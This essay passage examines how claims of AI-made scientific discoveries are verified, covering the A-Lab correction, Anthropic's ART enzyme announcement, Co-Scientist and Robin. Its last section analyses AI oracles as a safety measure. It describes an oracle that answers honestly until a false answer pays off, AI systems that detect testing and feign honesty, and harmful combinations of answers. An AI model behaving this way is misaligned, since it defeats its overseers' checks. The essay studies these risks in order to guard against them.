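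Automating the judgement of results can weaken a check the most. Someone judging a result has to ask what else could explain it, and a fixed rule covers only the explanations its designers thought of. In a closed loop, the judgement also determines when work on a target stops. If the laboratory wrongly records a success, it moves on to the next target, so no later experiment exposes the error.

### The A-Lab's 17 days

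*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in *Nature* in November 2023, presented the A-Lab's first results. It reported that in 17 days the laboratory had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 it attempted, a success rate of 71%. To the researchers' knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previously reported synthesis. The researchers took the targets from the Materials Project database and cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's predictions.

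AI models trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours at the chosen temperature, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. If less than half the product was the target, the software could propose new recipes. The laboratory tried 355 recipes in all.

The scans used *X-ray diffraction*. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles, so each compound produces its own pattern of peaks. A mixture produces the overlapping patterns of all its compounds, and somebody has to work out which compounds are present.

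The A-Lab's software did this in two steps. First, a neural network compared the scan with the patterns of known compounds containing the same elements, and with the pattern expected from the target. The researchers simulated the target's pattern from its predicted structure because they had no measured one. A hundred variants of the network each made a prediction, and the share that agreed served as the confidence score.

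The second step was *Rietveld refinement*, which calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture should produce and adjusts the mixture's details until the calculated and measured patterns match. Specialists normally guide this process, but the A-Lab used an AI agent rewarded for reducing the mismatch. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two known compounds. It recovered the proportions fairly accurately. This showed that the agent could estimate amounts when given the correct compounds, but not that it could detect an incorrect list of compounds.

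### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media soon after publication, as Chemistry World (2024) reports. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then joined him for a full reanalysis. It covered the original 41 compounds and two more that the A-Lab's researchers had made by reworking failed attempts by hand. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the 43 was a new material.

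The A-Lab's researchers had classed 36 of the 43 compounds as full successes. For the other seven, the target made up less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern was a very poor match for the measured one | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
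| There was no evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a version with the atoms mixed at random was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most common problem, which Cheetham and Seshadri also found in GNoME's list of crystals, is that predicted structures give similar metals fixed positions instead of letting them mix at random. The A-Lab simulated its targets' diffraction patterns from the Materials Project's predicted structures, which are ordered in this way, so the check shared an assumption with the prediction it was supposed to test.

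Five of the compounds were probably variants of lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s. In some of these, the metals scatter X-rays so similarly that diffraction can barely distinguish an ordered arrangement from a random one. Another compound, containing magnesium, vanadium and copper, would have produced an extra peak at 9.3 degrees if its metals were ordered, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees, so they could not show whether it was ordered.

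Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab made three compounds as predicted, all of them already reported, which would be a success rate of 5%. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which gave them lower-quality data, and they don't claim that their alternative explanations are definitive. But they didn't need to prove those explanations, because a pattern is not evidence of a new compound if known compounds explain it equally well.

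### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World, he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that the new data supported the claim that the compounds had the right ingredients. This could not settle the main objection, because ordered and randomly mixed versions of a compound contain the same ingredients.

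*Nature* later published an *Author Correction* (2026). In it, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty, and say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the remaining 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. (This is a different group of 36 from the one in the table.)

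The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%. The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

The correction settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. The gap between 63% and 5% remains, partly because the two groups define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues do not. Under the broader definition, the evidence for the 36 is reasonable. Szymanski and colleagues say that the patterns fit satisfactorily only if the target is included, and outside reviewers assessed the reanalysis. But Szymanski and colleagues were checking their own work, and they used the original scans, so they could not detect anything those scans had failed to measure.

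People, as well as automation, contributed to the original error. They decided that a compound missing from certain databases was new, wrote the paper and approved it for publication. People also make mistakes with Rietveld refinement. In a post to a crystallographers' mailing list, Kleeberg (2024) quoted an account of a competition in which users of the method made up a disproportionate share of the worst performers. Replacing the software with a hurried or poorly trained person would not have fixed the check.

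### When an experiment fails

A failed experiment may mean that the prediction was wrong or that the procedure didn't work. Suppose that a prediction has a chance p of being right, and that the procedure succeeds with chance s when the prediction is right and never when it is wrong. After a failure,

chance that the prediction is right = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If a prediction has an 80% chance of being right before the test, and the procedure succeeds 70% of the time when the prediction is right, the prediction still has a 55% chance of being right after a failure. With a 95% success rate, that chance falls to 17%. A failure is therefore strong evidence against a prediction only when the procedure is reliable. A repeat of the same procedure may fail for the same reason. If a different procedure with a 70% success rate and unrelated weaknesses also fails, the chance drops from 55%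 to 26%.

The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets. Szymanski and colleagues blame slow reactions for 11 of these failures and errors in the predictions for three. One target's ingredients evaporated, and another target formed a glass rather than a crystal. For the last, the calculations had already suggested that more stable compounds would form instead.

Some of these explanations have better support than others. For the target whose ingredients evaporated, the researchers measured the product's composition and found little more than half the expected proportion of phosphorus, which is direct evidence that the procedure failed. In one of the three cases blamed on the predictions, every attempt produced a well-known compound that the calculations had wrongly classed as highly unstable. This error made the target look more stable than it probably is.

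The evidence for slow reactions is weaker. The researchers tried the 11 targets again, heating six to higher temperatures and regrinding and reheating the other five. They report that each method produced one target, although Leeman and colleagues think one of the two is a long-known mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides. The other nine may need more heat or time, or their predictions may be wrong. If the A-Lab's software had recorded all 11 as false predictions, it would probably have rejected some correct ones.

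In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King, who led the work on the robot scientist Adam, argues that more autonomous systems must be able to "distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment" and recognise when an instrument isn't good enough for the job. He lists this among the problems still to be solved. He also wants AI scientists to keep negative results and disagreements on record instead of replacing them with a single current answer.

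Errors of this kind can spread in a closed loop. The A-Lab keeps a database of the reactions it has observed and uses it to skip recipes whose outcome it can infer. This can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%. But if the software misidentifies one product, the laboratory may then skip a recipe that would have worked.

### Conditions for trusting the result

A robot-run experiment can count as verification if the laboratory guards against these errors. How much these safeguards slow testing depends on which step is slowest. The estimates below use the A-Lab's corrected figure of 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day.

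A *positive control* is a sample that should pass, such as a compound that chemists already know how to make by a similar reaction. If it fails, the laboratory should not count other failures in the same batch against the predictions. Each of the A-Lab's furnaces holds up to eight samples. Using one place in each full batch for a positive control would cut the number of candidates tested by an eighth, from 21 a day to about 18, if the furnaces are the bottleneck.

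A *negative control* is a sample that should not pass. The A-Lab could use a known, randomly mixed version of a compound that the database predicts to be ordered. If the software reported the ordered version, chemists would know not to trust it on that question. They could prepare such samples in advance, so each would take only an eight-minute scan. By the 3/n rule, 300 negative controls without a false alarm would put an upper bound of about 1% on the false-positive rate for similar samples. Those scans would take 40 hours, and the A-Lab's ordinary work uses the scanner for less than three hours a day.

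The laboratory should keep the original measurements, including those from failed experiments, and release them so that critics don't have to reconstruct them from graphs. This takes staff time but almost no laboratory time. Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023) note in *What is missing in autonomous discovery* that many instruments still store data in proprietary formats that are hard for others to use, and that researchers often lack the training or incentive to organise data for other people. The A-Lab makes several grams of each product, so it could also keep some for another laboratory to measure.

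Repeating an X-ray scan won't reveal what X-rays can't detect. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring the chemical composition of new materials as well as their structure. Neutrons may also distinguish two metals that scatter X-rays almost identically. If a second measurement took an hour, using it on all 353 samples would take nearly 21 hours a day, but using it only on the 40 reported successes would take 40 hours in total. Neutron measurements would cause much longer delays, because they require a reactor or particle accelerator and researchers often wait months for a turn.

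Chemists should remake some of the reported successes, chosen at random, and analyse them without knowing what the software concluded. Ten repeats out of 40 would have a 70% chance of including at least one of the four compounds later found to be inconclusive. If each repeat took a chemist a day, the ten would delay an announcement by two working weeks but would not slow the robots. Far fewer repeats are enough to detect a widespread problem. If Leeman and colleagues are right that at least 40 of the 43 compounds were not what the A-Lab claimed, a single random check using their standards would have had at least a 93% chance of picking one of them. King says other laboratories should also reproduce the results on their own equipment.

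The analysis should be able to reject the claim that the target compound was made. The software should compare the best explanation that includes the target with the best one using only known compounds, including randomly mixed ones. The laboratory should decide beforehand how much better the explanation with the target has to be. It should also test the software on compounds it was not trained on. These steps mostly need extra computing and take little laboratory time.

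Having experts review every pattern would be much slower. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if human analysis is the slowest step. If a careful analysis took half a day, one specialist would need about 177 working days for all 353 patterns, but only 20 for the 40 reported successes. A laboratory could let software guide the search and have specialists check every result it intends to publish. It would still miss some compounds that the software wrongly recorded as failures, unless the specialists also checked a random sample of the recorded failures.

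## What evidence should come before announcing an AI discovery

More than two years after the A-Lab's paper appeared, its researchers removed the word "novel" from the title, claiming less from the same X-ray scans. A laboratory can avoid such a correction by matching its wording to its evidence before announcing a result.

### A scale of claims

The table lists six levels of evidence, using the protein that Claude designed to bind RBX1 as the example. The last three rows give wording that researchers could use if later tests succeeded.

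| Level | What has happened | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | An AI or a person has proposed an answer | "The model predicts that this protein binds RBX1" |
| Shortlisted candidate | The answer has survived filters or expert review, but nobody has tested it | "This protein is worth testing" |
| Single positive assay | One laboratory has measured one property, with controls | "The protein bound RBX1 in our assay" |
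| Demonstrated function | Experiments show what the thing does and rule out the main alternative explanations | "The protein stopped RBX1 from working in human cells" |
| Independent reproduction | A group with no stake in the answer got the same result in its own experiment | "The protein stops RBX1 from working in human cells" |
| Use in practice | The thing achieves the outcome that finally matters | "The protein treats the disease" |

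Each claim in a project has its own level of evidence. Two companies, both paid by Anthropic, measured the RBX1 design's binding by different methods, so the claim that it binds has almost reached independent reproduction. The claim that it stops RBX1 from working is still a prediction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* is accurate if a binder's only job is to bind, but a reader thinking of medicines could easily take "working" to mean more than binding.

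"Discovery" is harder to place on the scale because the evidence it requires depends on the claim. Someone who claims only to have seen something, such as a comet or a DNA sequence, has discovered it once others can see it too, but someone who claims to know what it does needs to have demonstrated that function. Other researchers should reproduce the result independently before anyone treats it as settled, for example by entering it in a database as a known fact.

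### The enzyme system that Claude found

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours looking for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses.

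*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search reported in Anthropic's preprint. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and no person intervened during the search. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes from a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. They then scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

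One report came from an agent that was reading the raw DNA sequence around the gene for an unusual enzyme in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The agent noticed a partner gene and a run of evenly spaced repeats. Before filing the report, it counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic named the arrangement ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

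The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. A CRISPR array stores guides that direct an enzyme to a particular stretch of DNA. ART arrays have 3 to 21 copies of their repeat, but none has the *cas* genes found near CRISPR arrays.

Anthropic's scientists then tested whether cells use the array and found that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The team acknowledges in the preprint that it has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs.

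| Claim about ART | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats lie near the enzyme's gene | DNA sequences | An observation that others can check |
| Cells copy the repeats into short RNAs | Anthropic's laboratory test and published virus data | Positive assay |
| The enzyme acts on those RNAs | No direct test | Prediction |
| ART could be used to edit genes | Resemblance to other systems | Prediction |

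Anthropic wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the system, ART, as a molecular machine that could turn out to be a new way to edit genes. That hope has some basis, because the few known systems that share ART's features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. But so few examples are weak evidence, and calling ART a machine implies that its parts work together, which nobody has shown.

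Anthropic said that it doesn't know what ART does, and the summary on its research page repeats this, but the caveat is easy to miss in the coverage. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) puts the comparison with CRISPR in the headline and the uncertainty about ART's usefulness in the line below.

### Is finding a pattern a discovery?

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post in which one biologist said that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The biologist thinks the real discoveries come from working out what such a system does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

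The history of CRISPR gives this objection some support. Researchers described the repeats in 1987, but an experiment first showed that they protect bacteria from viruses in 2007, and scientists turned the system into a tool for cutting chosen DNA in 2012. Nearly all the value came from the later work. Still, somebody had to notice the repeats first, and it seems fair to call that the discovery of a pattern. It seems fair to describe ART's result the same way, provided that the announcement uses the word "pattern".

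AI also strengthens the objection by making patterns faster to find. Claude's agents produced 19 reports in less than a day. If a team needed a year to work out the function behind each one, a single run would create 19 years of work. A laboratory that announces every pattern as a discovery will soon have announced many patterns whose function it doesn't understand.

Recul quotes several outside scientists. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, found the work "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved further study. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary and said they do not demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism.

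### Who found it first

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. He told CNN that the two findings are essentially the same. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022. Mestre had used Claude heavily during his doctorate, and drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems were on his private Claude account, according to Recul.

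Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude. *Media Monitor* reports that Anthropic denies this, and that Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway. He doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

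Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders can't yet compare it with Anthropic's. If he is right about priority, ART is still real, but calling it "novel" was a mistake. If he found the same pattern independently, his work would partially reproduce Anthropic's. The agent's literature search could not have prevented the mistake, because it could show only that nobody had published the pattern.

A claim that an AI worked autonomously also needs evidence. Anthropic says that people wrote the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work, while the agents judged which candidates were interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems do grunt work well when experts direct them. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Bisht, Kumar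 and colleagues note that in several other well-known cases, people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. An announcement can avoid most of this dispute by listing what people did and what the AI did.

### Co-Scientist's bacterial tails and liver drugs

Two results from Google's Co-Scientist have more laboratory evidence. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations within two days. Google DeepMind reports that the explanation Co-Scientist ranked first was the same as the team's, that some of these bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Penadés asked Google whether the system had seen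 his files, and Google said it had not.

Years of experiments already supported the explanation, but none of them came from Co-Scientist. The match tests Co-Scientist's ability to suggest good explanations. Suppose the problem had 20 plausible explanations. A system that ranked them at random would put the right one first 5% of the time, so a match would be impressive if this was the only trial. But if 20 laboratories had each tried the system on such a problem, the chance of at least one lucky match would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and people would repeat the lucky laboratory's story. To judge the match, a reader needs to know how many similar trials failed.

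The team had also published part of the answer in 2023, when it reported that the pieces of DNA involved take tails from viruses. Co-Scientist therefore had less to work out than the word "unpublished" suggests. It is fair to say that Co-Scientist proposed the explanation that the team's experiments supported.

In Gary Peltz's search for drugs against liver fibrosis, two of the three drugs Co-Scientist proposed blocked scarring in live human liver cells. Google DeepMind says both also helped liver cells regenerate. These results count as demonstrated function in cells, but they don't justify calling the drugs treatments for fibrosis, because a drug that works on cells in a dish may not work in a patient's liver. Both are existing drugs, so doctors already know something about their safety, which should shorten the path to a trial.

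The test is much weaker evidence that Co-Scientist picks drugs better than Peltz does. Two of the five drugs worked, and a random split of the five into groups of three and two would put both successes in the group of three 30% of the time.

### Robin's drug for an eye disease

In May 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, announced that its AI system Robin had proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which cells at the back of the eye deteriorate. Bisht and colleagues cite it as an example of what AI systems have proposed. Robin suggested helping these cells engulf waste and picked drugs that might do so. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results to choose further drugs. The best of the drugs tested was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

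Ripasudil made human retinal cells grown in the laboratory engulf more waste. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment to measure which genes the drug affected. It showed increased activity in a gene that helps cells export fats. This was a useful clue to how the drug works, but the announcement included no tests in animals or in patients with the disease.

The evidence supports the claim that ripasudil made retinal cells engulf more waste, but FutureHouse's preprint went further and called the drug a novel treatment. That would be true only if engulfing more waste in a dish predicted slower loss of sight, and how well it does so is unknown. Calling ripasudil a "candidate treatment" would have been accurate.

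### Reasons to announce early

An early announcement lets other laboratories join in. If one laboratory has a 20% chance of working out ART's function in a year, ten laboratories with the same chance, each trying a different idea, would have an 89% chance between them. Some would also have equipment or experience the first lacks. Keeping a promising pattern private until its function is clear could delay the answer by years.

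Publishing also records who had the idea and when. Mestre has no such public record to point to. Disputes like his may become more common, because different AI systems tend to propose similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave hypothesis-generating tasks in two natural sciences to 12 leading models from four providers, and the models' answers were similar in meaning. Two laboratories that ask AI the same question may well get the same hypothesis at about the same time.

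### Reasons to wait

False leads use up tests that other candidates need. Suppose AI systems produce 100 leads, of which ten are true, and an assay costs $20,000. If the developers announce all 100 and three laboratories each run the assay on every lead, the testing costs $6 million, with $5.4 million of it spent on false leads. If the developers first run the assay themselves, and it passes 90% of true leads and 5% of false ones, they spend $2 million and announce 13 or 14 leads. Testing those in three laboratories costs about $800,000 more. The total of about $2.8 million is less than half the cost of testing all 100 in three laboratories, though the first assay misses one of the ten true leads.

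Most of this saving comes from avoiding duplicate tests. If laboratories could see which leads were already being tested, and only one tested each lead, announcing all 100 would also cost $2 million. But the developers would still be using other people's money and instrument time instead of their own.

Even reading a lead takes an expert's time. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim deep in a long AI report can invalidate all of it. Catching such an error may take a scientist with deep expertise, and the developer can usually pay for that review more easily than each reader can.

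Corrections also tend to arrive late and reach fewer people than the original claims. The A-Lab paper's title changed long after the press had reported the lab's new materials. The MIT paper on AI in materials research had spread widely before the university disowned it. Two cases don't show how far corrections usually spread, but an organisation that gains from publicity has little reason to promote a correction as hard as it promoted the result.

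The two sets of reasons conflict less than they seem to. Others need the data to test a claim and the date to settle priority, and a plainly worded preprint provides both. The harm comes mainly from claiming a higher level of evidence than a result has reached. Anthropic could have released the same DNA sequences on the same day under the title "an unexplained repeat array beside a known enzyme", and other laboratories could have started work just as soon. They might have been less interested, which is the real drawback of careful wording.

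### A public register of AI hypotheses

*Preregistration* means recording a hypothesis, and how to test it, before seeing the results. Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository where scientists would preregister every hypothesis that an AI generates. Readers could then see how many predictions a system had made and how many had failed, information that is missing from the story of Co-Scientist's match.

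A register could also settle disputes about who was first without making anyone reveal their work. A scientist can publish only a *hash* of a document, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Anyone shown the document later can recompute the code and confirm that the document existed when the code was published. If Mestre had registered his analyses this way, outsiders could now check at least part of his claim.

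One weakness of a register of AI hypotheses is that a system could enter a million overnight, and its owner could claim credit for whichever turned out to be true. The register would need to treat entries as dated records rather than discoveries, and show each system's failures beside its successes. It might also have to charge a small fee or require a concrete plan for a test. Organisations could still hide predictions by not registering them, unless journals or funders refused to accept results without a prior entry.

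Zitnik suggests a more modest version, in which the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. A laboratory could do this without waiting for a central repository.

### Reporting every test

A laboratory that tests 20 useless drugs, with a 5% chance of a false positive each time, is more likely than not to get at least one apparent success. Someone who reads only about the success can't allow for the other 19 tests. Reporting all the tests fixes this, and the failures can also be useful. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failed reactions chose conditions for making new compounds. Its choices worked better than those of experienced chemists.

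Developers of AI research systems often leave out information that readers need to check a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems, most of them for computational research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but they had released the execution logs or the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to repeat a run for only 38%. Only 38% of the systems had any reported method for checking that a result was new. The sample is small, and the raters agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files, so the figure for novelty checks is rough.

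Ding and colleagues propose a checklist for reviewers that links each missing disclosure to the error it could hide. The items they examined include how researchers chose which results to report and where people intervened. The ART preprint did fairly well by this standard, since it gives the number of partner families the agents scored and the number of reports they filed.

### Planning for enough samples

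A *power analysis* works out before an experiment how many samples it needs. *Power* is the chance that the experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For a comparison of two equal groups, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate,

samples per group ≈ 16/d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' true averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. Detecting an effect of one standard deviation requires 16 samples per group, and detecting an effect half that size requires 64.

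A laboratory with a long backlog is tempted to use too few samples per test. Suppose it has 640 samples, one hypothesis in five is true, and true effects have a Cohen's d of 0.5. It can test five hypotheses properly, with 64 samples in each of two groups, or 20 hypotheses with 16 per group, which cuts statistical power to about 28%.

| Plan | True effects found | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
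|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hypotheses, 80% power | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 20 hypotheses, 28% power | 1.1 | 0.8 | 42% |

The thin plan finds slightly more true effects, so it can make sense as a first screen if the laboratory retests the positive results. About two in five of the positives would be wrong, so the plan is a poor basis for an announcement. Experiments with low power also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, much as the optimizer's curse inflates top scores.

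### Which rules are in force

Some of these ideas are already requirements in medicine. Since 2005, the leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. US law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results, whether or not the drug worked. These rules cover drugs proposed by AI, but only once they are tested in patients, so they don't apply to a claim like Robin's, which is based on experiments on cells in a dish.

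Publishers' rules about AI mostly concern who wrote a paper. In 2023 *Nature*, *Science* and arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, said that an AI system cannot be an author. They hold human authors responsible for the content and ask them to disclose significant use of AI. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, after AI made such papers easy to produce in bulk. That rule reduces the load on arXiv's moderators but sets no standard of evidence for discoveries.

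*Nature*'s journals also ask authors in the life sciences to explain how they chose their sample sizes. This encourages power analysis without requiring it, since authors can answer that they did no calculation.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Central register of AI hypotheses | Proposed by Bisht and colleagues |
| Checklist of tests, selection and human involvement | Proposed by Ding and colleagues |
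| Public registration of clinical trials | In force |
| Disclosure of AI use, and no AI authors | In force at *Nature*, *Science* and arXiv |
| Explanation of sample size | In force at *Nature*'s journals for the life sciences |
| Independent reproduction before publication | Not a general requirement |

The publishers' rules don't apply to a company's own website. Anthropic published its ART announcement and the first version of the preprint on its website on the same day. The preprint went up on bioRxiv, a public server for biology papers, on 11 October, two weeks after the dispute over who had found the pattern first began.

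## Whether verification capacity limits the safe use of an oracle

A laboratory that announces a result too early can publish a correction. It can be much harder to undo the harm from acting on a bad answer, especially one from an AI that is more capable than its users and may have goals of its own. AI safety researchers have proposed using such an AI only as an oracle, which answers questions and leaves all action to people. One argument holds that people could then use it safely only as fast as they could check its answers:

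1. An oracle's answers may be wrong, and the oracle may have chosen some of them to mislead.
2. It is safe to act only on answers that pass independent verification.
3. Verifying an answer uses v units of verification capacity, and people have V units in each period.

If these premises are true, people can safely act on at most V/v answers per period, however capable the oracle is. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 hours of instrument time a month and needs 100 hours to verify each answer. It can safely use at most 20 answers a month, whether the oracle offers 30 or 30,000.

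Some answers will fail, so the usual number will be lower. A more capable oracle could bring it closer to 20, but never above.

### Where the premises come from

The concern about misleading answers goes back at least to *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They feared that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals, and found that even an AI that only answers questions would be hard to control. They examined several methods of control, but the V/v limit came later.

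In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle could be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Even so, they tried to design oracles whose answers people could read safely without checking every one. Their position is therefore less strict than the premise that only verified answers are safe to act on.

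The idea of a limited capacity for checking comes from recent work on AI in general. Catalini and colleagues call people's ability to audit AI output a key constraint on deploying it safely. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) derives limits on any process that can screen many candidates with little effort but verify only a few. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) explains why handing the checking to another AI may not help. If a person is accountable for the outcome, somebody has to verify the second AI's work too, so the final check still falls to a human reviewer, who can read only a limited amount.

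### Answers that are cheap to check

Some answers take almost no effort to verify. Anyone can check a number's factors by multiplying them, however hard they were to find. Formal proofs are a more valuable example. It took 17 hours to translate OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations into Lean and verify it. At that rate, a single system working all year could do this for about 500 such proofs.

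The Lean kernel also breaks the chain that *Flow-by-Flow* describes, because experts can examine this small program once and then rely on it for every proof. The limit would then be the remaining human step, confirming that a formal statement matches the original problem. If that took two days, one mathematician could approve about 125 proofs a year.

Readers of *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024), an online essay about getting useful work from an untrustworthy oracle, disagreed about how useful its answers would be. One thought a proof checker might handle much of the core research needed for a goal as ambitious as enhancing the human brain. Another thought an oracle could probably produce proofs safely, but that proofs would not be enough to change humanity's prospects. The second reader's doubt seems justified in medicine, because nobody can yet state "this drug is safe" in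 a form that a proof checker could check.

When people have to check answers by reading them, a better oracle can make checking more expensive. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. An assay doesn't become less reliable because errors are rare, so this problem affects the people who interpret results more than the measurements.

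### One check, many uses

Verification capacity limits how many of an oracle's answers can be used safely, but not how valuable each answer can be. If an oracle designs a vaccine, scientists can verify the design once and manufacturers can then make a billion doses. Each batch needs quality control, but nobody has to repeat the trials that showed the vaccine works. Twenty such answers a year could be worth more than thousands of small ones.

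Some answers also raise the limit on verification. Suppose the laboratory that can verify 20 answers a month asks the oracle for a cheaper assay. It uses ten of that month's tests to compare the new assay with the old one, and finds that the new one is just as accurate at a tenth of the cost. It can then verify 200 answers in every later month.

Using an oracle's assay to check the same oracle's drugs is risky, because an oracle that is trying to mislead could design an assay that passes its own harmful molecules. The laboratory should therefore try the assay on samples that the oracle did not choose, including compounds known to be harmful, and keep using the old assay on some new drugs. These precautions protect against harms that the laboratory already knows how to detect.

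### Low stakes and track records

Many answers, such as the earlier choice between two solvents, don't need a separate test because a mistake would do little harm and the laboratory would soon notice it. It could follow thousands of such recommendations without knowing anything about the oracle's goals.

This works only if the answers stay harmless when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an oracle that optimizes for the long-term result might give a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together. For example, each step in making a toxic compound might look like routine chemistry.

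When more is at stake, how much a long record of correct answers justifies trust in an oracle depends on why it might give a wrong answer. Suppose people initially think an oracle has a 60% chance of being reliable, a 30% chance of being careless and wrong 1% of the time, and a 10% chance of being strategic. A strategic oracle answers correctly until a false answer would achieve something important. The table shows how 300 correct answers in a row should change those beliefs.

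| Type of oracle | Probability before | Probability after 300 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60% | 84% |
| Careless | 30% | 2% |
| Strategic | 10% | 14% |

The record nearly rules out carelessness, because a careless oracle would answer 300 questions without an error only about 5% of the time. But a strategic oracle would have produced the same record as a reliable one. The probability that the oracle is strategic even rises slightly, because the probability that it is careless has fallen.

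Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the podcast host Wiblin in April 2026 that current systems can probably detect when people are testing them, so a system that seems honest may be pretending.

Random testing makes it harder for an oracle to deceive people, but if they test 2% of its answers, a single false answer has a 98% chance of going untested. The threat of a test would deter the oracle only if it would lose more than 49 times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. If success meant escaping human control, there might be no penalty large enough.

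### Harms that a test misses

Passing a test doesn't make an answer safe, because a test measures only certain properties. A drug might block its target in every assay and still damage the liver after two years. Checking for more kinds of harm takes more laboratory time per answer. If each answer needs five 100-hour tests instead of one, a laboratory with 2,000 hours a month can verify only four answers a month instead of 20.

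In a comment on Fischer's essay, the writer Gwern describes how a plan can pass every check and still cause harm, even if the oracle isn't trying to deceive anyone. In the example, researchers ask an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. They generate the plan dozens of times, read every step, inspect the oracle's internal workings and find nothing suspicious. But because they are looking for harmful steps, they don't notice that the plan never changes the default password on the databases it uses. Within hours, strangers get into the databases and copy the oracle, and soon thousands of people are using it without its safety training.

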